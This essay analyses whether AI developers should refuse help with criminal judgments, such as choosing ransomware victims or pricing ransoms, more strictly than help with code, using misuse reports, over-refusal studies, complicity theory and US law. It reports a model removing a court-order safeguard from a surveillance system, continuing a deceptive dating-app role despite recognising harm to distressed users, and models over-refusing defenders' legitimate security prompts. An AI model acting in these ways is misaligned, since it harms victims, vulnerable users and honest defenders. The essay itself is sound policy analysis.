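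Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or tell whether a program was running it. A person may have been copying commands back and forth. The timing of the retries also doesn't show who chose the 40 finance-related files that the attacker stole.

The attacker reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them, causing the schools serious harm. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) quotes Bitdefender's researchers as saying that nothing in the approach "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have". If they are right, the attacker made most of the judgments themselves and the model saved them some tedious work. The model may have added little to what the attacker could already do, even in the technical work.

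### Why judgment might be the scarce input

Criminals have mostly made their own judgments, but the history of ransomware suggests that those judgments matter a great deal. *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, argues that ransomware grew because criminals found better business models. The technology was mostly old, and many of its elements had appeared in banking malware for nearly a decade.

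Two of the changes RUSI lists involved judgments about victims. Criminals switched from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms. They also began running attacks by hand so they could choose what to steal from each victim and how much to demand. The other changes included cryptocurrencies, specialisation, and brands that victims would trust during negotiations. RUSI doesn't estimate how much each change contributed, so we can't credit all of ransomware's growth to better judgment.

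RUSI also argues that criminals already have more potential victims than they can use. In 2023, the Cl0p group exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit and obtained data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. The group showed signs of struggling to manage so many. Such a group would gain little from another way into more networks, but could gain much more from help deciding which victims to pursue first and what to demand from each.

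That extends RUSI's argument, and RUSI does not expect AI to transform ransomware. It thinks criminals will keep using existing methods while they remain profitable. Technical help is still useful when there is a surplus of victims, because someone has to break into each network, search it and copy the data. If AI does this work faster, the same number of criminals can attack more organisations.

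Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain more precisely when judgment matters in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They point out that attackers have usually had to choose between studying one target, such as a bank, for months and sending the same attack to a million people, because they can't study a million people individually. This is why attackers using ordinary ransomware make the same threat to everyone, even though most people probably have something on their devices that they would pay more to protect than to recover their files.

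Their formula for the value of an attack is:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

An exploit here means one successful use of the vulnerability against a victim. The profit per exploit is the revenue from that use minus the cost of turning it into money, including the cost of tailoring a demand. The table applies the formula to an attack, using invented numbers.

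| Version of the attack | Profit per victim | Victims | Development cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same demand for everyone | $2 | 10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 loss |
| A model tailors each demand for $1 | $5 − $1 = $4 | 10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 gain |
| A person tailors each demand for $6 | $5 − $6 = −$1 | 10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 loss |
| Same demand, cheaper code | $2 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 gain |
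| Same demand, more victims | $2 | 20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 gain |

The attack loses money if the criminal demands the same amount from every victim. If a model can raise the profit from each victim to $5 for $1, the attack makes money. The additional harm is much greater than the extra $3 from each person, because a criminal who expects to lose $10,000 has no financial reason to attack. The model's judgment could therefore be responsible for all the harm to the 10,000 victims.

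The formula explains how a judgment can add harm, but it doesn't imply that judgments add more harm than technical work, because making the code cheaper or reaching twice as many people has the same effect. This is a problem for the trade-off reading. In the example, a developer that refused to tailor the demands but made the code $20,000 cheaper would leave the criminal with the same $10,000 gain.

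The advantage of delegating also depends on the number of victims. Suppose a criminal has broken into ten companies and a person can assess each one for $500. If a well-chosen demand brings in an extra $50,000 per company, the criminal would pay a person the $5,000 if no model were available, so using a model saves only a small part of the gain. With 10,000 victims worth a few dollars each, nobody would pay a person to assess them, so a model could make it possible to tailor demands that otherwise wouldn't be tailored. The second premise is therefore more plausible for mass attacks than for attacks on a few large organisations.

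### What the Enron experiment tested

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do this kind of work on about half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers sorted the messages by employee, gave each set to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe the people that employee was writing to. The model used clues spread across many messages to correctly identify one man who was having an affair with a coworker.

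Searching all 150 mailboxes this way would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, each mailbox would cost $20, far more than the $1 in the example above. A blackmailer who found one usable secret would have to make more than $3,000 from it to profit. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall quickly. They noted that a small OpenAI model was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, for about a hundredth of the price. Their 2025 costs are therefore a poor guide to what such a search would cost now.

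The experiment tested whether a model could find a secret, which is only part of the judgment. Nobody had to decide whether the affair was the best way to pressure the man or how much he would pay to hide it. The request to describe someone's contacts is closer to asking for facts than to asking what those facts are worth, although the answer gives a blackmailer most of what they need. The researchers could not learn whether a tailored threat would have earned more than a generic one, so the increase from $2 to $5 in the example has no experimental support.

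Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are still useful to criminals. If 10% of attempts fail because the model invented something, the criminal loses only 10% of the value. That is reasonable when the mistakes are scattered across many small attacks, but less so when the same mistake affects every demand, as a lost decryption key would, or when the operation has only a few targets and each one matters. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's findings for that reason. A delegated judgment would again help criminals most in mass attacks, which can tolerate many bad answers.

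### When engineering does the harm

Some of the most serious cases involved very little delegated judgment. In case GTG-50027, an independent consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design and build Lakana 360, a system for intercepting communications nationwide. According to Anthropic, the system monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It could recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, flag those using encryption and produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

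The intelligence service would decide whose number to enter. The consultant made the most important decision about the system's design. Malian law requires a court order before officials can obtain certain records, and Claude removed that check from the dossier component at the consultant's request. Claude did the engineering and did not analyse the dossiers. Anthropic doesn't link the system to any particular arrest, but it notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

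Some of the features do contain judgments. For example, the software infers which people are meeting in secret, so someone had to decide what counts as a suspicious pattern. But even if officials had specified every rule themselves, they would still have needed someone to build a system to apply them to 25 million SIM cards. A safeguard that covered only judgments would not have prevented most of Claude's contribution.

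GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, also relied on Claude mainly for engineering. They targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. They then built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen personal data, which let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The hacktivist already knew which movement they wanted to harm, but building the search engine would previously have been difficult for one person.

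These cases don't refute the second premise, which says only that judgments add substantial harm and makes no comparison with code. But they count against the trade-off reading, because a stricter rule on judgments would have slowed neither person much.

### What a criminal could use instead

Even a very useful judgment adds little harm if the criminal can easily get it elsewhere. The simplest alternative is to make the judgment themselves. Ransomware groups chose victims and set ransoms long before they had language models, and an experienced extortionist probably knows more about what companies will pay than a model does. A newcomer has more to gain from the model's advice.

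Some judgments also require skills that the person doesn't have. The operator behind the Chinese effort to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the Syrian dialect, translated the replies and advised the operator during live conversations. It also profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money problems or separation from their families. The operator could have hired an Arabic-speaking specialist, but that would have taken time and money and brought another person into a secret operation.

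Another option is an open-weight model. Lakana 360 is the clearest recent example of a harmful operation that didn't need a hosted model once it was built. It uses models on its own premises to write the dossiers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. Another actor, GTG-50020, sent its website-attack tool's model requests through a local gateway. A gateway only passes requests on, so the models themselves may not have been running locally.

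Carlini and colleagues used open-weight models for some of their searches. One based on Meta's Llama 3.2 described 540 of a researcher's photos, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then summarised the descriptions, which included private medical information. Another, from Alibaba's Qwen family, searched a million images from the web and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. For the Enron affair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model they found that could reliably make the connection. In early 2025, a criminal might have needed a hosted model for the hardest judgments and used an open-weight model for rougher sorting. These results don't establish that current open-weight models would fail at the hardest judgments.

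Evidence from criminal markets is also incomplete. ZeroFox and other researchers saw rapid growth in the trade in criminal chatbots and stolen AI credentials in the first half of 2026, but had not yet seen anyone selling a packaged kit for attacks by AI agents. Criminals seem to want models with fewer restrictions, but the chatbot trade doesn't show whether they want them for code or for decisions. Stolen credentials help a criminal get around an account ban, but they are a weaker substitute because the hosted model can still refuse the request.

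Criminals can find substitutes for technical help as well as for judgments. Anthropic found several groups using PentAGI, a publicly available framework that automates much of an attack, or tools derived from it. The value of a refusal depends on how much worse or more expensive the alternative is. If the existence of alternatives made refusal pointless, that would undermine many of the existing rules on code too. Judgments may be easier to replace in one respect, because ranking ten companies takes a capable general model and no special tools. But a criminal with thousands of victims needs a model that is both cheap and good at reading large amounts of private text.

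Researchers could compare the alternatives directly by giving the same descriptions of past ransomware victims to experienced negotiators working alone, novices with a hosted model and novices with an open-weight model. Each group would estimate what the victims paid, and the researchers would compare those estimates with the actual payments. If the novices did equally well with either model, refusals by the hosted model would prevent little harm from this kind of valuation.

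Small differences in quality could still matter. In the example with 10,000 victims, the hosted model raised the profit from each victim to $5 before its $1 charge, and the criminal made $10,000. Suppose the hosted model refuses and the criminal uses an open-weight model that also costs $1 per victim. If the open-weight model raises the profit to $4.50, the criminal makes $5,000 and the attack still goes ahead. If it raises the profit to only $4, the criminal breaks even and has no financial reason to attack.

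## Whether requests for judgment have fewer innocent uses

A refusal can prevent serious harm and still be bad policy if it turns away a hundred honest people for every criminal. According to the third premise, refusing judgments turns away fewer honest people than refusing code does, because a smaller share of the people who ask for judgments have a legitimate purpose.

The premise that requests for judgment have fewer innocent uses than requests for technical work is true by definition if it covers only requests made for a harmful operation. But a model often receives only a question, such as how much a mid-sized hospital would pay to recover its records, so the premise is useful only if it covers everyone who sends questions like that. It then means that criminals make up a larger share of those people than of people who ask for, say, a script that copies files.

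### The case for the premise

Much technical help is dual use. Campbell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how a "persistence mechanism" works, the part of a malicious program that keeps it on a machine. Defenders need to know this to remove the program, but so does anyone trying to write one. In their sample of defenders' prompts, models refused 34.3% of those about analysing malware, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, and none of those about reading system logs, which has less to do with attacking.

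Defenders can't solve this by choosing milder words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts the models had refused, and measured how often each program rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted mostly to the subject, which defenders can't avoid.

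By contrast, few jobs seem to involve working out which stolen file would frighten its owner most. A defender can remove malware from a hospital's network without knowing which patient would pay the most to keep a diagnosis secret.

Records of misuse can't confirm this impression. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used Claude to develop malware. That is the share of wrongdoers who wanted malware, but the premise is about how many of the people who want such help are wrongdoers. There could have been three honest malware analysts for each of those 560 accounts, or 3,000, and a study of banned accounts can't show which.

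### What the scope of a security test reveals

Authorised security testing supports the premise more strongly. Before a penetration test, the client and the tester agree in writing which systems the tester may attack. The tester needs scripts, exploits and sometimes a convincing phishing email, but doesn't need help choosing another company to break into. If a user who claims to be testing one company's network asks which other companies look rich and poorly defended, the claim becomes much harder to believe.

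A scope counts more against a user than in their favor, because it records what somebody plans to attack but doesn't show that the owner agreed. Anyone can write one. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, kept a "scope file" for each target, much as a professional tester might.

A list of targets that keeps growing is more suspicious. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, ran automated reconnaissance that used the findings from each round to add targets to the next. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, including retailers, healthcare providers and government agencies in several countries, and no single client could have authorised work against all of them. Honest testers' lists also grow when they discover forgotten servers, so a monitor would need to check whether the added targets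 belong to the same client.

Many companies run bug bounty programs, which invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and pay for what they find, so an honest researcher may well ask a model which company to look at next. Criminals can also join these programs. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

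### Honest people who put a price on stolen data

The premise that requests for judgment have fewer innocent uses is harder to defend for valuation, which doesn't depend on the scope of a test. Anyone who negotiates for a ransomware victim, as some people do professionally, needs to estimate what the attackers will accept and what the victim stands to lose. Insurers need similar estimates to set their prices.

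Researchers also study ransom negotiations to help victims. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 attacks on organisations and 237 negotiation transcripts to inform victims' strategies. Meurs works for the Dutch police. In the transcripts, victims who exchanged ten or fewer messages with their attackers never got a discount, while 86% of those who exchanged more than 100 did. This doesn't prove that negotiating for longer lowers the price, because attackers may have kept talking to the victims they expected to pay, but a victim with a deadline would still want to know it. Of the 119 victims in the attack records who paid, at least nine then faced another demand.

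Criminals could learn from the same paper, which compares the payment rates of different gangs and describes one gang's pricing as apparently "sub-optimal". Meurs and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could in theory exploit research on offenders' decisions, but judge their findings to be "of far greater value to defenders than to offenders".

Other work has the same double use. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* reports a survey that asked people what they would pay to recover lost files and how much compensation they would want for losing them. The researchers used the answers to calculate the most profitable ransom, which an extortionist would want to know. The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* describes research on 481 attacks in which insured organisations paid up to 2.8 times as much as others, although they were no more likely to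 pay. An insurer could use that figure to price its policies, but it would clearly interest a gang too. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) proposes a way for the two sides to agree on a price without the attacker learning how much the victim values the data, though the victim has to work out that value first.

Someone who really works in this field may still have a dishonest purpose. Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of an American incident-response company. The BlackCat gang paid him to reveal those clients' negotiating positions so that it could demand more from them, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*. In July 2026 a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison. The department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* says that the information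 he revealed included the limits of victims' insurance policies. If Martino had asked a model to estimate the most a client could pay, he could have supplied a true job title and authentic documents. A programme that gives verified professionals wider access might well have admitted him.

### Ranking files by the harm they could do

A blackmailer might ask for stolen files to be sorted by how badly they could hurt someone, but European law also requires organisations to do something close to this after a breach. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses control of personal data must tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. To decide, it has to consider factors including how sensitive the data is and how much there is, as Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* explains.

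The EU's cybersecurity agency has published a way to score this. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) uses the formula:

severity = (data context × ease of identification) + circumstances of the breach

The data context is a score from 1 to 4 that depends on whether the data is simple, behavioural, financial or sensitive, adjusted for the situation. Ease of identification lowers the score when it is hard to tell whom the data describes. The last term adds points for circumstances that make things worse, such as malicious intent. The harms include fraud, physical harm and "significant humiliation".

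An extortionist's ranking wouldn't match ENISA's exactly. ENISA measures the possible harm to the people described in the data, while an extortionist cares about what somebody would pay. Secret merger plans might contain almost no personal data and still be worth a large ransom. But a file of named patients' diagnoses would be near the top of both lists. A hospital deciding whom to warn first could ask a model for the ranking in much the same words as the person who stole the file.

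Honest people also ask about pressure tactics and target selection. *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026), by Australian government criminologists, is about how victims decide whether to pay. Anyone advising victims needs to understand which threats work on them. A bank's fraud team might ask which customers a scammer would approach first, so it can warn them. A journalist might want to reconstruct how a gang chose its victims, and a novelist might need a plausible threat against a fictional mayor.

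The premise therefore holds for only some pairs of requests. Many more honest people need a file-copying script than need to know which of a hospital's patients would be easiest to blackmail. But far more honest people need a ransom estimate than need working ransomware. Anthropic's rules for code reflect such differences. According to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models block ransomware development and mass data theft, while riskier work that both attackers and defenders do is directed to a verification programme. A developer who made a strict rule for all judgments and a looser one for all code would refuse to give a victim's negotiator a ransom estimate and might help someone build ransomware.

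### Why rare criminals make for bad flags

Even if judgment requests come from criminals more often, criminals may still be so rare that most refusals affect honest people. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that users send a model 100 million valuation requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is criminal. A classifier catches 90% of the criminal requests and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Suppose also that half of the criminals reveal what they are doing, for instance by mentioning that they hold stolen data, and that an equal number of innocent users say something similar.

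| | All valuation requests | Requests with suspicious context |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Criminal | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Criminal and flagged | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Innocent but flagged | 999,900 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 99% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. When it screens every valuation request, it wrongly flags nearly a million people, or 111 for each criminal it catches. When it screens only the requests with suspicious context, it wrongly flags 50 people but catches half as many criminals.

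A more accurate classifier would help, but not enough. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of innocent requests, only 15% of its flags across all valuation requests would be correct. With the original error rates, half of its flags would be correct only if about 1 request in 91 were criminal.

The 99% is probably too high. An incident responder with copies of stolen files looks much more like an extortionist than an ordinary user does, so the classifier would make more mistakes in this group. But even if it wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent people in the second column, 90% of its flags would be correct.

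The third premise could be true and still help little in identifying criminal requests. Suppose that only 1 in 100,000 requests for file-copying scripts is criminal. Valuation requests would then be ten times as likely to be criminal, so the premise would be true for this pair. But by the same arithmetic, only 0.9% of the classifier's flags on valuations and 0.09% of its flags on scripts would be right. Knowing the context helped far more, raising the criminal share 5,000-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. Real figures would differ, but context could be the better signal even if its advantage were much smaller.

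Whether 111 wrong flags are too many depends on how much harm they do and how much they help to prevent. If a flag leads to a refusal, a student writing an essay about ransomware loses a few minutes. A hospital whose systems are down may need an answer within the hour, and Campbell and colleagues point out that defenders under attack can't spare the time to reword their prompts. A developer might accept these delays to prevent a mass killing, but the case for accepting them is much weaker if they only prevent ransom estimates that the criminal could have made alone.

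Context matters for code too. A model has as much reason to refuse an admitted extortionist the file-copying script as the ransom estimate, which weakens the trade-off reading. But Guru and colleagues also see a serious risk from an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself from machine to machine. A ransom estimate can't spread by itself, so its danger depends more on who asks for it and why.

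### How much the context can reveal

Individual requests in a harmful operation can look ordinary. In the GTG-27006 case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, ask for price quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, including magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic describes the requests as "individually mundane". Most were technical, since they carried out purchases the manager had already decided on, so a safeguard that covered only judgments would have missed them.

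Elsewhere in the same account, however, the manager had used Claude to write briefings that explicitly described the purchases to a director as a way around European trade controls. A classifier reading one quote request at a time could not have detected this, but a monitor that read the whole account could have connected the requests to the briefings.

Anthropic's toxin cases are harder, because even a thorough investigation left the purpose unclear. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop medicines such as painkillers, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. The choice of target doesn't show whether the work is for medicine or weapons, because botulinum toxin, which several countries have pursued as a weapon, also treats migraines and muscle spasms. A second researcher redesigned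 toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports.

Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because its purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons and these were new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when it has no reliable way to identify the user's intent. The circumstances, including state support and attempts to hide the users' locations, gave Anthropic reason to investigate. But it doesn't claim that either researcher meant to cause harm, and it banned both for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve.

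A user's identity may reveal less than their activity. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Of the nine accounts it tied to GTG-27005, the group that designed the attack drones, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. Refusing everyone connected to a suspicious group would have blocked many harmless requests.

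Users' descriptions of their purpose are unreliable for a different reason. Anyone can claim to be a novelist or an authorised tester, so the claim should make little difference either way. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused more often when users claimed authorisation. The gap was largest for prompts with attack vocabulary, which they refused 50.0% of the time with the claim and 28.7% without it. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to leave out the claim, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A statement that incriminates the user deserves more weight because few people have a reason to invent one, but criminals who know this will try to avoid making one.

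Sometimes the conversation contains no such evidence. In GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character and kept talking.

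## Responsibility for deciding and for supplying the means

The fourth premise is that whoever decides bears more responsibility than whoever supplies the means. Picking a hospital to extort does seem worse than writing a program that copies its files. The premise matters most when a refusal would prevent little harm.

### What makes a contribution worse

Complicity is a contribution to a wrong somebody else commits. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, distinguish it from two other kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect on the wrong, such as those who pardon a crime long after it ended, are not complicit.

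A chatbot that ranks ten companies for a criminal makes a secondary contribution, because the criminal still has to attack one. An agent that picks the company, breaks in and sends the extortion demand is closer to a co-principal, if a model can be one.

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) makes blame for complicity depend on four things: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for their own act, how much the act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The blame is "pro tanto", which means it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

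*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, breaks down both responsibility and the size of the contribution. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. The size of the contribution depends partly on how central it was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it and whether the contributor helped plan the harm.

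Suppose a criminal tells a model that they intend to extort a company, then asks it either to write the ransomware or to pick the victim from a list of ten companies. The table shows how the factors apply to each request.

| Factor | Writing the ransomware | Picking the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Extortion | Extortion |
| Knowledge | The criminal has stated the purpose | The criminal has stated the purpose |
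| Centrality | High if the criminal can't program | High for the company picked, lower for the crime as a whole |
| Closeness to the harm | The program itself locks the files | A person still has to act on the choice |
| Reversibility | The criminal can keep, reuse and share the program | The criminal can change the choice until the attack begins |
| Planning role | Small if the criminal specifies the program | Large |
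| Shared purpose | The model can work from a specification | The model has to compare victims by the criminal's own aim |

Picking the victim is worse than writing the program when judged by planning role and shared purpose, but less bad when judged by closeness and reversibility. The list of factors doesn't make planning outweigh the others, so the premise holds at most when other things are equal.

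How central a contribution is depends on how one describes the wrong. The British ransomware seller GTG-5004 apparently couldn't write encryption without Claude, so without that help there might have been nothing to sell. Someone who asks which company to extort already plans to extort one, and will probably find a victim even if the model refuses. But if the model names a law firm, that firm can fairly complain that it suffered because of the model's answer, even if the total number of victims didn't go up.

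Shared purpose is also less clear than the table suggests. The summary divides it into how far the purposes overlap, how strongly the contributor holds them and how far they guide what the contributor does. A model that ranks companies by how much they would pay uses the criminal's aim to guide its work, but it need not want the money, just as a tax adviser need not care whether a client gets richer. *On Complicity and Compromise* does not require a shared purpose for complicity, so someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even if they don't want it to happen.

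Much of the intuition behind the premise may come from what each request reveals about the crime. A criminal can ask for a file-copying script without revealing the crime, but usually has to mention the stolen data to get a useful ranking of victims. The model that wrote the script seems less responsible because nothing in the request pointed to a crime. Once the criminal has admitted to extortion, as in the table, the two requests no longer differ in this way.

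### Taking part without making a difference

Criminals' helpers often say that somebody else would have done the same work. *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age*, by the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, is about harms for which this excuse is often true. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk on the book, people commonly assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. Groups can do terrible things while each member truthfully says that they made no difference and had no control.

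Kutz's solution is the "participatory intention", an individual's intention to do their part in something a group does together. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains that this intention makes individuals accountable for a collective wrong whether or not their contribution caused it.

In a ransomware gang, the programmer and the person who picks the victims both intend to do their part in the extortion. Under Kutz's theory, both are accountable for it, even if the gang could have replaced them. This is a reason to refuse to help a known criminal even when the criminal could get the same help from an open-weight model. The reason applies equally to code and to decisions, so it doesn't support treating them differently.

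It is also doubtful whether a model can have a participatory intention. Pauer-Studer argues that people can also be complicit because their professional roles depend on the principles of the organisation they work in. Her account concerns people, but something similar could apply to a model. The app studio behind GTG-15001 had Claude play thousands of fake dating partners, a role that existed only as part of the deception. Anyone in that role would be involved in the scheme, whether they chose whom to flatter or only translated the messages.

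### How the law treats helpers and organisers

Under American federal law, people who aid, counsel, command or induce a crime can be punished as principals. Supplying the means can therefore be enough for a conviction. Someone who lends a gun for a bank robbery, intending to help, can be guilty of the same offence as the person who chose the bank. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar without knowing the buyer is a burglar is not guilty, because an accomplice must have a guilty state of mind as well as contribute to the crime.

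The law distinguishes more between roles at sentencing. Under guideline §3B1.1, a judge adds two, three or four levels to the seriousness of an offence if the defendant had an aggravating role, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2025). The four-level increase applies to an organiser or leader of criminal activity that had at least five participants or was "otherwise extensive". For a defendant with little or no criminal record, going from level 20 to 24 raises the recommended sentence from 33–41 months to 51–63 months.

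The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) lists seven factors that separate leaders and organisers from mere managers:

- decision-making authority
- the nature of the person's participation
- recruitment of accomplices
- a claimed right to a larger share of the proceeds
- the degree of participation in planning or organising
- the nature and scope of the crime
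- control and authority over others

A title such as "boss" doesn't settle whether someone led a conspiracy, and a conspiracy can have more than one leader. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the same factors in a later case, available on FindLaw, where most of the evidence about the defendant's role came from wiretapped conversations. Logs of a criminal's exchanges with a model could similarly be evidence of which of them made the decisions.

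The guideline's factors of decision-making authority and planning fit a model that picks victims, but a model doesn't recruit accomplices, claim a share of the money or, usually, command anybody. A human consultant who named the best victim and then left might not qualify as an organiser either. The guideline treats deciding as one sign of running a criminal group, so it only partly supports the idea that deciding is worse in itself. It also increases the leader's punishment without excusing the person who supplied the tools.

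The law on organised crime distinguishes more sharply between deciding and supplying the means. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) makes it a crime to conduct an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering, or to participate in conducting them. In *Reves et al. v. Ernst & Young* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this covered an accounting firm whose audits of a farming cooperative had dealt with the value of the cooperative's fuel plant. The court held that a defendant must take part in the "operation or management" of the enterprise itself, and that the firm had not.

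*Reves* seems to support the premise only in part. It separates people who direct an enterprise from people who provide it with services, but the service in this case was itself a judgment. The accountants produced a valuation that others relied on, and the court still treated them as outsiders. By analogy, a model that estimates what a stolen database is worth might resemble the accountants, while one that decides which company a gang will threaten is closer to the gang's management. Different kinds of judgment request may therefore carry different degrees of responsibility.

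The boundary of the test is uncertain. Thomas (2012) points out in *How Does One Operate or Manage an Enterprise?* that the Supreme Court never fully defined the test. In *United States of America v. Gregory Swan* (OpenJurist), the court clarified that either operation or management is enough. Madel, in *The Modern RICO Enterprise*, argues against courts and commentators who have read *Reves* as protecting outside accountants and lawyers. Someone who falls outside this part of RICO can still be guilty of helping with the underlying crimes.

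### What carries over to a model

A court can't convict a model, and the sentencing guideline counts only criminally responsible people as participants. So a criminal who directs a hundred AI agents but no people isn't a leader of participants under the guideline. Delegating doesn't remove the criminal's liability, however, because federal law also covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

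However, delegating a choice to a model can mean that no person considers the victim. When a gang leader tells a human accomplice to pick a target, the accomplice can refuse, and others can ask the accomplice to justify the choice. In the attack drones that GTG-27005 designed, an onboard model could select people and order a detonation without human involvement. Whoever launched the drones would be responsible for the deaths, but nobody would have judged that those particular people should die. If the model had only helped to build a weapon that a person aimed, that person would have made the judgment.

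This reason for treating target selection separately doesn't require models to be capable of guilt. It is strongest when the choice could kill or imprison someone and the model acts on it directly, and weaker for a ransom estimate that a criminal reads and then adjusts.

Anthropic trained and ran a model that did some of the work of choosing GTG-2002's victims and writing its malware, but the company did neither itself, as an accomplice would have. It could have restricted either kind of help. Because its control over the two is similar, its responsibility doesn't automatically increase when the help is a decision. What the company could foresee is a better basis for a distinction. It can easily predict what a declared extortionist will do with a list of the most vulnerable companies, but not what an anonymous user will do with a file-copying script.

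### Direct and facilitated harm in the companies' rules

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the current approach to the constitution in January. The company uses the constitution in training but warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to it. In the January text, Anthropic asks Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to somebody who later breaks in, though both may have acted wrongly.

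The locksmith comparison doesn't distinguish making a decision from supplying a tool. If Claude ranks ten companies and a criminal attacks the first, the harm comes through the criminal's free action, just as it would if Claude had written the malware, so both are facilitated harms. If Claude runs the attack as an agent, both the choice of target and the code can be part of a direct harm.

A second distinction in the constitution comes closer. Claude should hold its uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than its instructed behaviour. A criminal who says "extort this law firm" has chosen the victim, while one who says "find someone to extort" has left the choice to Claude. The second criminal did ask for a victim, so the choice isn't wholly uninstructed, but Claude would still be the one who chose the law firm. The constitution doesn't develop this distinction into a rule about judgments.

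OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts its rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised it in October 2026 because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That standard covers both writing a program and choosing a victim, since either can have foreseeable consequences.

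Mowshowitz found that the Spec's most basic prohibitions hadn't changed, and that a new note bars models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. A model that may not pick a victim therefore shouldn't have another agent pick one.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October 2025, gives more detail on how the model should handle requests to help with crime. If a user has revealed an illicit purpose, the model should refuse to provide guidance, instructions, actionable steps or improvements to the user's plan. This rule covers both advice on whom to extort, which would count as guidance, and malware, which would count as actionable help. In one example, the model should refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb if the user says they want to build one, but should do the calculation if the user hasn't said so.

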